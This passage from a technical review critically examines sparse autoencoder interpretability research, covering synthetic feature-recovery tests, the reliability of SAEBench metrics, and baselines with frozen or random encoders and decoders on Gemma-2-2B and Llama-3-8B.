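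Coates and Ng also compared sparse coding with the threshold encoder as they reduced the number of labeled images. The two performed about equally with many labels, but sparse coding did much better with few. On STL-10, a dataset designed for learning from few labels, sparse coding scored 59.0 per cent and the threshold encoder 54.9. Both used the same learned dictionary, so the advantage came from computing better codes, not from learning better directions.

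The classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiments could combine 12,800 coordinates and had thousands of labeled images per class. This is close to a full probe, where theory predicts that the choice of directions matters least. The experiments also used only 108 dimensions, where the formula gives a cosine of 0.36 between a given feature and the best of 1,600 random directions, compared with 0.10 for the much larger dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. Coates and Ng never tested whether a single dictionary element matched a concept, as researchers now claim SAE latents do.

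## Synthetic data in which the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check whether an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B has found them. Experimenters can make this check with artificial activations. They pick the feature directions, decide which features are on in each sample, add up the directions of those features, and train an SAE on the sums alone. They can then compare the SAE's directions with the true ones.

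Korznikov and colleagues ran this test with 32 features per dimension, matching the number of latents per dimension in their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Earlier toy studies typically used about 2. They drew 3,200 feature directions uniformly at random in 100 dimensions. Features fire independently, with strengths near 1, and about 20 fire in a typical sample. In one version, every feature has a firing rate of 0.00625. In the other, the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, which imitates the long tail of rarely firing latents in real SAEs.

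Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values in the data. The four designs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains nested portions of the dictionary so that each portion has to reconstruct the activation by itself. A feature counts as recovered if at least one decoder column has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions typically reaches only 0.34 in this space, so a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

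| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three failing designs still explained about 0.67 of the variance with equal rates, and all four designs explained about 0.71 with long-tailed rates. The paper's first version described a broader failure, but the latest limits the claim to three of the four designs.

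### Why the rare features go missing

The long-tailed result follows largely from the firing rates. Rank the features from most to least frequent. The rate at fraction $q$ of the way down the list is $10^{-1.2-4.3q}$, and the top fraction $q$ produces this share of all firings:

$$S(q) = \frac{1-10^{-4.3q}}{1-10^{-4.3}}.$$

The top tenth of the features produces 63 per cent of firings ($S(0.1) = 0.63$), and the bottom half produces 0.7 per cent. Since all features have similar strengths, their shares of the variance are about the same as their shares of the firings. An SAE with no latents for the bottom half would therefore lose less than one per cent of the variance, so adding latents for those features would barely reduce the squared error. Korznikov and colleagues found that almost all the recovered features were frequent ones.

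The firing rates only partly explain these results, though. If the 7 to 9 per cent of features that three designs recovered were the most frequent ones, they would account for 50 to 59 per cent of firings. The explained variance was 0.71, so more than a tenth of the variance must come from latents that match no feature. On the same assumption, the 43 per cent that TopK recovered would account for nearly 99 per cent of firings, yet TopK reconstructed no better than the other designs.

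### The failure with equal rates

BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features when all were equally common, so frequency can't explain why it missed the rest. Those three features produce about 0.1% of the firings, so the other latents must have explained about two thirds of the variance with directions that don't match the true features.

That is easier than it sounds. Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the features. For a given activation, pick the 20 directions with the highest cosines and add them up, each weighted by its cosine. In 100 dimensions the squared cosines of these 20 average about 0.078, so their sum is $s \approx 1.57$. With the best overall scale, the weighted sum explains a share of roughly

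$$\frac{s}{1+s} \approx 0.61$$

of the activation's squared length. A dictionary with no training at all would therefore score about 0.6 here, and the failing SAEs scored 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues note that people would normally read 0.67 as fairly strong reconstruction, but in this space most of it comes free.

The features in this test also interfere heavily with each other. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and an encoder uses exactly the true feature directions. The reading for an active feature is then 1 plus noise from the other 19 active features, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19/100} = 0.44$. The readings for the 3,180 inactive features are noise of about the same size, centered on zero. The 20 highest readings would include about 7 active features and 13 inactive ones. Even an SAE that started with the true directions would mostly activate the wrong latents,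 so training gets a weak signal about any single feature.

TopK nevertheless found almost all of them, so the data contain enough information for a one-step encoder to learn them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents per sample, which leaves training less room to settle on another representation. They may be right, but the result is strange because BatchTopK's rule fits these data better. The true number of active features varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary while TopK doesn't.

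BatchTopK could have failed either because its loss is lower at some wrong dictionary than at the right one, or because training got stuck before reaching the right one. Starting the SAE at the true features and checking whether it stays there would distinguish these explanations, but Korznikov and colleagues report no such run. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did start an SAE from the true features, but in a much smaller setting and to study what happens when L0 is wrong.

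### When L0 is wrong

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is on 40 per cent of the time, so an average sample has two on, and feature 0 tends to appear with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features all rotated towards feature 0. In a version where feature 0 tended to be off when the others were on, the latents rotated away from it.

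Mixing features in this way can lower the squared error. Suppose only one latent may fire while feature 1 is on, and feature 0 accompanies it with probability $q$, both at strength 1. A latent that writes $f_1$ misses feature 0 whenever it is present, so its average squared error is $q$. A latent that writes $f_1 + q f_0$ has an average squared error of only $q(1-q)$. The mixed direction reconstructs better, although it is not one of the true features.

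In a larger example with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, the SAE again found every feature when its L0 matched the true value. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at a low L0 such a plot would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

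None of this explains the equal-rate failure, because the L0 there matched the true value and independent features leave no correlations for the SAE to exploit. The toy results also show that BatchTopK's looser constraint doesn't cause failure by itself, at least when the features are perpendicular and fewer than the dimensions. The earlier synthetic test by Choi and colleagues supports this, since an ordinary ReLU SAE recovered its 3,072 directions almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that heavy crowding of features makes training hard and TopK's strict limit makes it easier, but no one has isolated either effect.

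A wrong L0 could still matter on real models, where the right value is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by measuring how strongly activations project onto decoder directions that should be inactive. In their toy models, this projection was weakest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the method gave an estimate of about 200 to 250, close to the L0 at which sparse probing performed best. They also found that many public SAEs use an L0 below 100. Korznikov and colleagues used 160 for their main results on the same layer, a little below that estimate, but they also tried values up to 320.

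### Correlated and hierarchical features

Treating features as independent is a simplification. A text about a poodle is also about a dog, so the features for the two presumably fire together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes such dependencies. Its standard model has 16,384 random feature directions, of which 10,880 form 128 trees. Each parent in a tree has four children. A child can be on only when its parent is, and two siblings are never on together. A few features fire often and most fire rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because they think a sparse autoencoder design that fails when the activations really are sums of sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model.

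Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on this benchmark and measured recovery by the mean cosine between learned directions and their nearest true ones. Random directions would also score above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the size of an activation in GPT-2 Small, the best of 16,384 random directions has a median cosine of 0.14 with a given direction. Chance would reach 0.31, the lowest score in the table below, only in a space of about 150 dimensions or fewer. Every design therefore learned something about the true directions, unless the benchmark's space is far smaller than a language model's.

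| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Mean cosine, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Mean cosine, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again did best. At an L0 of 20, explained variance ranks the four designs in the same order as recovery does. It is unreliable across different values of L0. TopK at 20 and BatchTopK at 100 explain almost the same variance, 0.897 and 0.891, but their mean cosines are 0.64 and 0.49. The results therefore only partly support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that explained variance doesn't reveal recovery.

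The other three designs may have scored low partly because Korznikov and colleagues trained them with settings reused from their own synthetic test. For his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, including JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka models, with the settings recommended for SynthSAEBench. Their mean cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. His measure is if anything stricter, because it pairs latents and features one to one. The comparison is loose, since the two sets of SAEs may differ in width, but it suggests that better training would close part of the gap to TopK.

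### The assumption inside the data

Each of these datasets consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, which is also the form of an SAE decoder's output. An SAE's success on them shows that it can decompose such sums, but not whether Gemma-2-2B's activations have that form. The datasets also contain nothing comparable to circular concepts such as the days of the week.

A failure is more informative, because it occurs under conditions that favour the method. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder. Correlated features probably do make it harder, but the difference in crowding makes it easier. The earlier calculation for an encoder with the true directions gave about 7 correct latents out of 20. For the Gemma SAEs, with 160 active features among 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 115 correct out of 160. This assumes that the model has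 those numbers of features, which nobody knows. Matching the ratio of features to dimensions did not give the synthetic test the same difficulty as the real problem.

Synthetic data can also understate how well random directions perform. In the test with equal rates, the activations vary about equally in all 100 dimensions, so random coordinates don't benefit from uneven variance as they can on a real model. We therefore can't infer how a random dictionary would score on a benchmark with a real model from its poor match to synthetic features.

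### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

Researchers have to rely on benchmark scores when they study real models, and Chanin's May 2026 audit of the SAEBench suite examines whether those scores are reliable. He correlated the scores with true recovery on synthetic data, tracked them during training, and reran each test on a fixed SAE with new random seeds. Besides the tests already described, he covered two that delete latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always coincide, such as a profession and a gender, deletes the latents tied to the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for one class and measures whether the damage stays within that class.

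For the first check, he used the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Each had 4,096 latents, and he assumed each would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, called "covered" in the table. A useful score should rise with recovery on tasks about covered features but not on tasks about the rest, which serve as a control. The numbers are rank correlations between each score and the mean cosine with the true features. The columns give the number of latents a probe may use, or the number that SCR and TPP delete.

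| Task | 1 latent (SCR, TPP: 10) | 4 latents (SCR, TPP: 100) | 16 latents (SCR, TPP: 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probe, one covered feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probe, combination of covered features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probe, covered and uncovered combined | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probe, one uncovered feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probe, uncovered combination (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
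| TPP, covered features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single covered features, although their mean cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore both score near the maximum while differing considerably in how many true directions they have found. SCR and TPP do much worse. Even with the usual setting of 10 deleted latents, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

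The good result for probing also depends on the data. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model, with five trained SAEs each. When features fired half as often, the correlation for 16-latent probes on single covered features fell to zero, which he attributes to an irregular relation between L0 and recovery in that variant. When features fired one and a half times as often, this correlation was perfect, but the correlation on uncovered features also rose to about 0.7. Five SAEs per variant are too few for precise figures.

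AutoInterp and RAVEL can't be checked on synthetic data because they need real text and a real model. So no result from data with known features supports the claim that a high score on either metric indicates true features.

### How far scores move without any real difference

For the second check, Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals during training. Sparse probing, AutoInterp and the averaged RAVEL score rose as training went on. The SCR and TPP scores computed by deleting 500 latents fell, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

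He also trained four closely related Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each and measured how much of the variance in every score came from the variant and how much from the seed. For the standard one-latent probe, the choice of variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variance and the seed for 71 per cent, and a different variant scored best with each seed. Only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants: four basic measures such as squared error, the newer probe suite with 113 datasets at one and at five latents, and the averaged RAVEL score. With a single training run per condition, the standard one-latent probe can therefore establish only large differences, whether between two designs or between a trained SAE and a partly random one.

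The third check is the reseeding experiment that produced the thresholds given earlier. The table below has fuller results. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. The smallest reliable difference between two runs is 3.93 standard deviations, which is $\sqrt{2}$ (because both runs are noisy) times 2.78 (because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise).

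| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probe, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probe, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Standard probe, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Standard probe, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| AutoInterp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, averaged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
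| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The averaged RAVEL score varies far less than Cause alone. Isolation is about as noisy as Cause, so if their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is 0.001, so the errors must nearly cancel, presumably because a run that edits more aggressively changes more of the intended attributes and also more of the others. The noise on a different SAE can be anywhere from half to twice as large, so the last column is a rough guide.

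### A random SAE and a scrambled one

In an appendix, Chanin reports how two deliberately broken SAEs score on the real benchmarks. Both derive from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125. The scrambled version keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder, so each latent writes back another latent's direction. The random version is a dictionary of the same width, with random weights throughout and a single threshold tuned to give the same L0. Chanin used fewer datasets for this experiment, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the table above.

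| Test | Trained | Scrambled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| 113-dataset probe suite, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| AutoInterp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, averaged | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scores worse than the trained one on all six tests. On both probes and on AutoInterp, the gap is around 0.1 or more, many times the noise from reseeding, so learned encoder directions clearly add something that random ones lack. But guessing would score about 0.5 on the standard probe and on AutoInterp, and the random SAE's scores are about two thirds of the way from there to the trained SAE's. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's probe scores might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

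On RAVEL, the random SAE scores well below 0.5, the score an edit with no effect would get. A likely reason is that its reconstruction is so poor that writing it back into the model damages attributes the edit should leave alone.

The scrambled SAE matches the trained one on both probes and AutoInterp, as expected, because those tests never use the decoder. RAVEL, SCR and TPP do use the decoder, and on them the scrambled SAE scores about as badly as the random one.

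## Experiments that freeze part of the autoencoder at random values

Korznikov and colleagues froze one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest, whereas Chanin damaged an SAE after training. They reason that if a metric reliably reflects feature learning, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than one that couldn't learn its directions, or couldn't learn when its latents fire. This argument depends on how much a partly frozen SAE can still learn, which differs a lot among the three baselines.

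The activations come from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta that has 32 layers. The Llama dictionaries have 131,072 latents, again 32 per dimension. Each training run used 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The main designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU, at five values of L0 from 80 to 320. Each baseline had the same training settings and data order as the fully trained SAE. At an L0 of 160, the researchers trained the BatchTopK and JumpReLU variants with three seeds. The main results at other values of L0 and all the AutoInterp scores come from a single seed.

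The baselines probably didn't do well just because the trained SAEs were poor, since a trained SAE from the same study scored about the same as one trained on far more data. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, while Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on 8 billion, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). At layer 12, the BatchTopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.721 on the probe with one latent, 0.849 with five, and 0.720 on RAVEL. The Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's noise tests scored 0.722, 0.852 and 0.706.

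### The headline numbers come from different baselines

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on three measures. The numbers are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The ± values are standard deviations across seeds.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.90 | 0.87 | soft-frozen decoder | 1 |
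| Probe, one latent | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | frozen decoder, covariance start | 3 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | soft-frozen decoder | 3 |

The abstract doesn't name the baseline behind the 0.87. It is apparently the soft-frozen decoder, for which the paper's discussion of AutoInterp gives 0.88.

The three matches with the trained SAE reported in the abstract come from more than one random baseline, which the abstract doesn't make clear. The next table gives every variant at layer 12. "Uniform" and "covariance" are the two ways, described earlier, of drawing the random starting directions.

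| Variant | Probe, BatchTopK | Probe, JumpReLU | Editing, BatchTopK | Editing, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.702 ± 0.009 | 0.562 ± 0.027 | 0.591 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.694 ± 0.015 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.551 ± 0.030 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.672 ± 0.036 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.739 ± 0.038 |
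| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.635 ± 0.010 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.623 ± 0.024 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.652 ± 0.015 | 0.400 ± 0.039 | 0.423 ± 0.043 |

For BatchTopK, the frozen decoder is within 0.03 of the trained SAE on the one-latent probe but 0.17 behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder ties with the trained SAE on editing but is 0.06 behind on the one-latent probe and 0.13 behind on the five-latent probe, where its score of 0.723 is slightly worse than the frozen encoder's 0.731. JumpReLU's soft-frozen decoder comes closer to matching the trained SAE overall, but it is still 0.03 behind with one latent and 0.11 behind with five.

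Much of this pattern arises because only the editing test uses the decoder. The SAE with a frozen decoder does well on the probe and badly on editing. Freezing the encoder affects both tests, and the SAE trails on both. One would expect these results if learning mattered in each part of the SAE and each test measured only some of that learning.

Choosing the best baseline separately for each metric also favours the baselines. There is one trained SAE but five baseline versions, and the highest of five noisy averages tends to be too high. If the five versions were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.01, the highest would exceed their true mean by about 0.012 on average. This is small compared with the editing gaps, but not with a probing gap of 0.03.

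### Three seeds can't establish a tie

Korznikov and colleagues used a one-sided t-test that allows unequal variances to check whether the trained SAEs were significantly better. Three model layers, two designs and five baseline versions give 30 comparisons per metric. Trained SAEs reconstructed better in all 30. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 on the one-latent probe and in 20 of 30 on editing. One of the 21 significant probe results, on Llama, was against a baseline that had collapsed. The gap was not significant in 19 of the 60 probe and editing comparisons, which is nearly a third, though the paper says "roughly a quarter".

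If training made no difference, about 1.5 of the 30 tests would be significant by chance. The tests aren't independent, because all five baseline versions in a set-up are compared with the same three trained SAEs, but 20 or 21 significant results are still far too many to attribute to chance. On these numbers alone, "trained SAEs usually do better" describes the results more accurately than "baselines match".

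The comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the models perform equally well. One of them is the main probing result, where the trained SAE scores 0.721 and the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.692. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap of about −0.025 to 0.08. The frozen-decoder SAE could therefore be slightly better than the trained one, or as far behind it as the frozen-encoder SAE is. If the true gap were 0.03, a test with three seeds and this much spread would detect it only about 40 per cent of the time.

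The gap is also smaller than 0.035, which by Chanin's figures is the smallest trustworthy difference between single runs of this probe. Averaging three evaluations of each SAE would lower that threshold to about 0.02, so evaluation noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Training adds more uncertainty than evaluation does. The scores of the three trained SAEs have a standard deviation of 0.026, nearly three times the 0.009 that Chanin found when he scored one SAE repeatedly.

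The soft-frozen decoder leads on editing by 0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.09 to 0.11. Three seeds are too few to tell whether keeping the decoder near its initial values helps editing, hurts it or makes no difference.

The AutoInterp results are even harder to judge because each variant has only one run. Chanin also scored an SAE several times with 200 randomly chosen latents, the number that Korznikov and colleagues use, and got a standard deviation of 0.010. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, not counting variation from retraining. A gap of 0.03 is about twice that, so it could be a real advantage for the trained SAE or mostly luck in the choice of latents.

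### The frozen encoder

Of the baselines, the frozen encoder best tests whether random directions can replace learned ones in a readout, because training can adjust only its thresholds. The table compares its probe scores with the trained SAE's, using uniform starting directions. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share columns show how far the frozen encoder scores above 0.5, as a percentage of how far the trained SAE does.

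| Set-up | Trained, 1 latent | Frozen encoder, 1 latent | Share | Trained, 5 latents | Frozen encoder, 5 latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.638 | 62% | 0.849 | 0.731 | 66% |
| Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.635 | 66% | 0.843 | 0.747 | 72% |
| Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.722 | 73% | 0.900 | 0.812 | 78% |
| Gemma layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.701 | 64% | 0.900 | 0.795 | 74% |
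| Llama layer 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.682 | 61% | 0.882 | 0.766 | 70% |

With one latent, the trained SAE scores significantly higher than the frozen encoder in all five set-ups. The gaps of 0.07 to 0.12 are well above evaluation noise, so learned encoder directions make single latents better concept detectors. But random directions with tuned thresholds achieve 60 to 73 per cent of the trained SAE's score above 0.5 on this probe, so most of that score is not evidence of learned directions. In three of the five set-ups, the frozen encoder's best five latents do at least as well as the trained SAE's best one.

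Chanin's wholly random SAE gives an independent check. With five latents, it got 68 per cent of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, close to the 66 per cent for BatchTopK at layer 12. The two experiments used different widths and partly different datasets, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both figures are well over half.

Of the two random encoders, Chanin's SAE scored 0.29 on RAVEL's editing test, while the frozen encoder with uniform directions scored 0.64 for BatchTopK at layer 12. Most of the difference is probably due to the frozen encoder's trained decoder, which Chanin's SAE lacks, so we can't attribute the frozen encoder's editing score to random directions.

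Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probe scores to chance matches in a very large dictionary. This is a reasonable explanation for the frozen encoder, but it doesn't work for the two decoder baselines, because their encoders have learned which directions to respond to.

The frozen encoder falls furthest behind on AutoInterp. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a judge who guessed on 100 passages would get more than 70 right less than once in 10,000 attempts. So some random directions do respond to text that a short description can capture. Korznikov and colleagues give examples from the frozen-encoder and soft-frozen SAEs, including latents for words expressing kindness and for names of sports teams. They picked these from the highest-scoring latents, so the examples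 don't show what a typical latent responds to.

The researchers also consider the objection that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of latents, so that testing them one at a time would underrate it. They reply that single latents have to be meaningful because people label, edit and steer with them. They add that the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline stays small with five latents, at 3.0 to 7.9 per cent. These percentages are shares of the trained SAE's raw score, and guessing alone would achieve more than half of that score. The 7.9 per cent, for BatchTopK at layer 19, comes from scores of 0.900 and 0.829, a gap equal to 18 per cent of the trained SAE's margin over 0.5. At layer 12, BatchTopK with five latents beats the best baseline by 0.052, which the researchers' own t-test, applied to the reported means and spreads, would count as significant. The five-latent results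 are therefore stronger evidence of learning than the percentages suggest.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder supplies two of the three headline numbers, so it matters how random it is. Whenever a training step takes a column's cosine with its random start below 0.8, Korznikov and colleagues move the column back to the limit. A column of length 1 at the limit is

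$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u, \qquad u \perp w_0, \quad \lVert u \rVert = 1,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting direction. The coefficient of $u$ is 0.6 because the squares of the two parts must add up to 1. Nothing restricts $u$ except that it is perpendicular to $w_0$, so training can point it anywhere in the other 2,303 dimensions.

Suppose that the model has a feature with direction $f$, and that its cosine with the starting direction is $a$. The highest cosine the column can reach with the feature is

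$$0.8\,a + 0.6\sqrt{1-a^2}.$$

A typical random column starts with a cosine $a$ of about 0.02 with the feature, and training can raise this to about 0.6. The column that starts closest to the feature has an $a$ of about 0.09 and can reach 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from the same constraint. They ask how likely it is that a given feature lies inside the cap of directions that some column is allowed to point in. For one column, the probability is at most

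$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\tau^2}{2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2304 \times 0.64}{2}\right) \approx 10^{-320},$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum cosine. For all 73,728 columns together it is still below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond what chance gives it at the start, and that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions.

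The bound is correct, but it concerns only exact alignment between a column and the feature, a cosine of 1. Every column can still reach a cosine of about 0.6, well above 0.02. In the earlier idealised example with 160 active features, reading along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 would classify about 87 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 97 per cent for the true direction and 57 per cent for the best random one.

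Groups of columns can do better. Suppose that $k$ latents fire together with equal strength and their columns share the same learned part $u$. The learned parts add up to a length of $0.6k$, while the random parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. The cosine between the sum and $u$ is then

$$\frac{0.6\,k}{\sqrt{0.64\,k + 0.36\,k^2}},$$

which is 0.95 for 16 latents. With 160 latents active on a typical token, the decoder could write a learned direction almost exactly even though no single column comes close to it. Whether the trained baselines do this is unknown, but the constraint allows it.

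Korznikov and colleagues also tried minimum cosines of 0.9 and 0.95 for BatchTopK at layer 12. The table adds the length of the learned part that each limit allows. The first and last rows are the fully trained SAE and the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest angle | Length of learned part | Probe, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
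| no limit (fully trained) | any | up to 1 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They point out that probing and editing scores hardly change as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95, and take this as further evidence that the two metrics don't depend on learned directions. But a limit of 0.95 still leaves each column a learned part of length 0.31, about 15 times the cosine that a random column typically has with a feature. The large drop in the editing score, from 0.681 to 0.562, comes when the columns are frozen completely. Letting each column turn by up to 18 degrees recovers three quarters of the gap in editing score between the frozen decoder and the trained one.

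The paper gives no spread for the limits of 0.9 and 0.95. If the standard deviation is around 0.04, as in the other editing results, the order of the first four rows could easily be due to chance. The drop in the last row is about three times that standard deviation. The probe results show no such drop, as expected, since the probe uses only the encoder.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues chose a limit of 0.8 because, while training a JumpReLU SAE, they noticed that it reconstructed well long before its decoder columns had moved far. After 5 per cent of training, explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most columns still pointed close to their random starting directions. After 10 per cent, explained variance was 0.82 and the cosines between the columns and their starting directions were still around 0.8.

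One hypothesis is that SAEs undergo lazy training, a term from the theory of neural networks. A network trains lazily if many small adjustments to its weights reduce the loss enough while keeping the weights close to their random starting values. If this were true of SAEs, the decoder directions people interpret would be mostly random, with small corrections that improve reconstruction. The soft-frozen baseline is meant to test this idea by forcing the decoder to stay near its starting values.

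The measurements cover only the first tenth of training, and another result suggests that the columns move further later on. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE explains 0.785 of the variance and the normal one 0.852. The two SAEs have the same starting weights, data order and settings, so if the normal SAE's columns never left the 0.8 cap, the limit would never take effect and the two would turn out identical. At least some columns of the normal SAE must therefore leave the cap, and they improve the reconstruction by doing so.

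The results are consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis. Most of the reconstruction comes early, and a decoder that stays within 37 degrees of a random start seems to edit as well as an unrestricted one, though this comparison rests on only three seeds. But 37 degrees is not a tiny adjustment in 2,304 dimensions, and the fully frozen decoder's poor editing scores show that the adjustment matters.

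### Editing scores near one half

The editing results at Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama look like near-perfect ties. To interpret them, write $C$ for the share of edits that change the intended attribute and $D$ for the share that also change an attribute they should have left alone. Isolation is $1 - D$, so the RAVEL score is

$$\frac{C + (1 - D)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C - D}{2}.$$

The do-nothing edit described earlier has $C = D = 0$ and scores 0.5. An edit that replaces all the model's information about Paris with its information about Tokyo has $C = D = 1$ and also scores 0.5. The score depends only on the difference between intended changes and side effects, $C - D$, which the next table gives in percentage points.

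| Set-up | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder, uniform | Frozen decoder, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | 44 | 46 | 28 | 12 |
| Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama layer 16, JumpReLU | 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

At layer 12, the trained SAE makes intended changes far more often than unwanted ones, so a baseline has a real effect to match. At layer 19, the trained SAE scores 0.51, which is hardly better than doing nothing, so a baseline that scores 0.49 has matched a method that doesn't work there. The same is nearly true on Llama, where the trained JumpReLU SAE scores 0.527.

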